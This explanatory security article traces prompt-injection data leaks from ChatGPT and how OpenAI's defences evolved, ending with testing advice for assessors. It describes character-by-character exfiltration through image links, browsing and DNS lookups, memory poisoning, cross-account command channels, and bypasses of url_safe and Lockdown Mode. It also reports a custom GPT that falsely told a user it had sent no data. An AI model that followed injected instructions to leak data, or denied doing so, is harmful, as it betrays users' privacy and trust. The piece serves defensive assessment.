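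In *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection*, Schwartzman (2024) reported a leak through ChatGPT's browsing tool and got much the same answer. He then tried MITRE, which helps catalogue software flaws, but it couldn't list a flaw in a web application that customers don't control. The Japanese agency IPA also declined to act, because OpenAI's terms made users responsible for what they typed and what they got back.

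The two kinds of report arguably deserve separate treatment. A missing barrier between containers is an ordinary software error that engineers can fix, and they can then test the fix. Nobody knows how to stop a model from ever following instructions in a stranger's text, so another successful injection may give engineers nothing specific to repair.

However, the image-link leak can't be attributed to the model alone, because the app that loaded the images was ordinary software. Microsoft had already fixed the same weakness in Bing Chat, and OpenAI eventually fixed it in ChatGPT, so Rehberger was right to treat it as a security flaw.

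OpenAI opened a Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March 2026 for problems that pose a real risk but don't meet its definition of a security vulnerability (OpenAI, 2026). The programme accepts prompt injections that make an agent, such as ChatGPT Agent, leak a user's data. OpenAI's two bounty teams can pass reports to each other, which should reduce the chance that neither handles a report. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* still directs security vulnerabilities to one programme and prompt injection to the other.

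An injection qualifies for the programme only if it works at least half the time. This excludes flukes, but an attack that worked a third of the time would still succeed against about 300 of 900 people exposed to it. The announcement doesn't make clear whether the programme covers a GPT whose own builder is the attacker.

OpenAI can repair a conventional flaw quickly. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, in October 2026 it fixed a flaw that let attackers steal a user's private chats through a shared link, eight days after researchers reported it, and paid them $5,000. OpenAI had rated the flaw critical, so both its severity and its type may explain the speed.

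### How the url_safe check works

Suppose an injected instruction has again made ChatGPT add an image link containing Ana's party note. With url_safe in place, the web version of ChatGPT first sends the link's full address to OpenAI's servers, which classify it as safe or unsafe. If the address is classified as safe, the app loads the image as before. Otherwise, the app leaves the image out and never contacts the attacker's server.

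OpenAI didn't publish the rules behind the verdict. The security company Tenable concluded from its own tests that the verdict depended on the domain, subdomain, any parameters in the address, and the conversation itself (Tenable's *HackedGPT*).

Microsoft took a simpler approach. Rehberger reported the leak in Bing Chat on 8 April 2023, and Microsoft told him on 15 June that the leak was fixed. Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* attributes the fix at least partly to a content security policy that let the browser load images from only four Bing domains. The browser blocked images from any other domain, whatever their addresses contained.

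Microsoft's rule is easier to verify because anyone can read the policy in the browser, but it prevents Bing Chat from displaying pictures from the wider web. OpenAI's check allowed more pictures, but outsiders had to work out its rules by trial and error.

Rehberger tested OpenAI's image check on the day he noticed it. He prepared 36 image addresses on his own site, one for each letter and digit, and nine of them still loaded. He could see no reason why the image for "a" loaded but the one for "d" did not. He was able to send the word "hi" to his server in two requests, one for each letter. Rehberger still called the check a step in the right direction and suggested that OpenAI also limit the number of images in a reply. Willison called it "half-baked" and expected attackers to find ways to hide data in subdomains or filenames.

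### How much the check slowed a leak

Before url_safe, a single URL could carry a whole passage. In Rehberger's Bing Chat demonstration, one request held a summary of about 200 characters. At that rate, a 500-character message would take three requests, compared with 500 requests at one character each.

The nine working addresses, taken in pairs, give 81 combinations, which is more than enough to represent 36 characters. An attacker could therefore in principle send anything by doubling the number of requests to 1,000. But browsers often don't request the same picture twice, and requests can arrive out of order, so an attacker would need many more addresses that passed the check.

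Schwartzman measured a similar limit on the browsing tool. As a safeguard, ChatGPT would open an address only if it already appeared in the prompt. He got round this by supplying a set of addresses in advance and having ChatGPT choose among them. ChatGPT opened at most ten addresses per prompt, so each prompt could send out about ten characters. A 500-character message would have taken 50 prompts, each slow enough for a user to notice.

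Short secrets had much less protection. A seven-digit postal code fitted into one prompt, and a 12-character password would have needed two. Schwartzman needed only one request to learn someone's age group, because he had prepared a separate address for each group. Someone judging a fix of this kind should therefore ask how short the most valuable data is.

### Missing apps and trusted domains

The web version had to request a safety check before loading a picture, and every other app needed its own code to do the same. The iPhone app lacked this code in December 2023, and Rehberger warned that others might too. The Android app and the macOS app that OpenAI released in 2024 also lacked it.

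The gap became more serious once ChatGPT gained a memory feature. In Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, Rehberger used the macOS app to show how a planted memory could make ChatGPT keep sending out a user's conversations.

OpenAI fixed the leak of data through images in September 2024, with version 1.2024.247, about 17 months after Rehberger first reported it. His post confirms the fix for macOS but gives no date for the iPhone and Android apps. After the fix, web pages and documents could still be used to plant memories in ChatGPT.

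The check also had a weakness on the web because it trusted some entire domains. Rehberger found two trusted domains where he could read the server logs, one of them belonging to a cloud storage service. An attacker could rent space there, have ChatGPT send data to it, and read the data in the logs. He reported this in October 2024, and in August 2025 he published a demonstration in which a malicious PDF used the storage service to steal a user's recent chat history (Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*).

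Tenable found a related problem. The check accepted every address on Bing, Microsoft's search site, including some that forwarded visitors to other websites. Tenable reported this on 10 December 2024, asked for updates six times by 4 March 2025, and published its findings with the problem still unresolved (*OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass*, 2025).

Around August 2025, OpenAI tightened its url_safe check enough to stop the attacks Rehberger had shown. The web version also stopped exposing the check's result to the user's browser, so outsiders could no longer observe the check, which made fixes harder to verify. The change is consistent with OpenAI having moved the check to its servers, as Rehberger had recommended in 2023.

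Attackers could still use the browsing tool to leak data one character at a time. By this time ChatGPT refused to add data to a URL, so the security company Radware supplied ready-made URLs, much as Schwartzman had. According to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, the company reported the problem to OpenAI on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December.

### Loading only public addresses

On 28 January 2026 OpenAI explained its new rule in a paper and in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link*. OpenAI runs a crawler, a program that records public web addresses as a search engine does, without access to anyone's conversations. ChatGPT may load an address automatically only if the crawler has already recorded that exact address. Otherwise OpenAI's software instructs the model to try another site, or warns the user that the link might contain information from the conversation.

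An address containing the text of Ana's note would fail this test because the address did not exist until the model wrote it. The rule doesn't depend on whether the website is reputable, so it addresses the weakness that Rehberger and Tenable had exploited. OpenAI said it rejected a simple list of trusted sites because such sites may forward visitors elsewhere and because frequent warnings teach people to click without thinking.

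Rehberger welcomed the paper in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, calling the change "a significant improvement". But he pointed out that his 2023 trick could still work if the attacker used pages the crawler had already recorded. Anyone with a large website probably has 36 such pages, one for each letter and digit. With thousands of pages, an attacker could assign one to each common word, and leaking 500 characters of English would then take roughly 90 requests.

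Rehberger suggested preventing ChatGPT from visiting the same address twice in a session, which would make repeated letters and words harder to send. He hadn't tested whether OpenAI already did this. He was also concerned that some of OpenAI's developers might not know about the rule and might release a feature without it, as had happened with the macOS app.

OpenAI is similarly careful about what it promises. The rule aims to stop ChatGPT from quietly putting a user's data into a URL that it loads. It doesn't prevent prompt injection or data leaks by other routes.

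### Check Point's findings

In 2026 the security company Check Point found two ways to get data out without using an image or web link. The first was from the Code Interpreter container, where OpenAI had blocked ordinary internet connections but programs could still look up the network addresses of websites. These lookups pass through outside servers, so the name being looked up can carry out a small piece of data.

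Check Point Research demonstrated the flaw with a custom GPT that acted as a personal doctor. A user uploaded a PDF of lab results and described symptoms. The GPT gave its assessment in the chat, while the researchers' server received it along with the patient's name. The user saw no request for approval, and when the user asked, ChatGPT replied that it had not sent the data anywhere.

OpenAI told Check Point that it had already found the underlying problem itself, and it finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026. It had published its rule on public addresses more than three weeks earlier, but that rule did not affect this route.

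The second route connected different users' containers. OpenAI let containers install software from an internal service, where they could also attach notes to the stored packages. According to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, one account's container could read notes left by another's. An attacker could leave a command in the notes and collect the result from them.

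The victim's chat first needed an instruction, from a pasted prompt, a shared conversation or a custom GPT, to look for the notes. In the demonstration, ChatGPT answered the victim's ordinary question while fetching emails from the victim's connected Gmail account and passing them to the attacker's account. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had shut down the service involved.

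These flaws resemble the one OpenAI addressed in 2024, but a different barrier failed in each case.

| Flaw | Barrier that failed | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Shared container, addressed in May 2024 | Between one user's own chats and GPTs | Access to that user's other files, but no way to send them out |
| Lookup route, fixed in February 2026 | Between the container and the internet | A way to send out data from the chat |
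| Package notes, since removed | Between different users' containers | A way to pass commands and data between accounts |

The 2024 fix could have worked perfectly without preventing either of the later flaws. Rehberger's finding that users had separate containers also still holds, because he had looked for shared files, and the packages came from a service outside the containers.

### Lockdown Mode

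OpenAI now offers a stricter setting called Lockdown Mode. Willison (2026) welcomed it in *OpenAI Help* when it reached personal accounts in June. It limits browsing to stored copies of web pages, stops ChatGPT from retrieving images from the web, and disables several other features that contact outside servers. Uploaded files can still contain injected instructions, and OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* says the setting isn't guaranteed to prevent exfiltration.

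Researchers soon found that pop-up windows opened from an HTML preview could get past Lockdown Mode's restrictions, as TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported in November 2026. According to Capstone Technologies Group's *ChatGPT Lockdown Mode Bypass Exfiltrates Chats Without User Interaction* (2026), the flaw was in the desktop app, Check Point found it, and OpenAI fixed it on 18 September. Lockdown Mode still removes many routes for stealing data, so it is worth using for sensitive work.

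### What an assessor should test

To test the image route, an assessor can ask ChatGPT to display an image from a server the assessor controls and to add a made-up phrase to the image's address. If the phrase appears in the server's log, the app has leaked it. ChatGPT should add the phrase itself, because Rehberger understands that it treats an address typed by the user as safe for that chat. Testing several addresses is better than testing one, because "a" passed in 2023 and "d" didn't.

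The assessor should run the same test in the browser and in every phone and desktop app that staff use, and repeat it after a major update. If the model refuses to write the link, the assessor has learned nothing about the app and should try another wording before recording a pass.

Links, web browsing, connected apps, file previews and the container's own network access each need a separate test. The receiving server's log is better evidence than ChatGPT's answer, as the medical GPT showed. But an ordinary web server's log would have missed data carried by DNS lookups, and the channel between accounts needed no outside server. For these routes, a customer has to ask the vendor what the containers can reach and who has tested this.

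To test the boundaries between sessions, the assessor can put a harmless file in one chat and look for it from a second chat, from someone else's GPT or plugin, and from a second account. Not finding it rules out shared files, but two accounts could have passed this test while exchanging data through the package service. An organisation can limit the damage from an undiscovered channel by disconnecting email and file services that staff don't need in ChatGPT, since Check Point's attack could reach only what the victim's session could reach.
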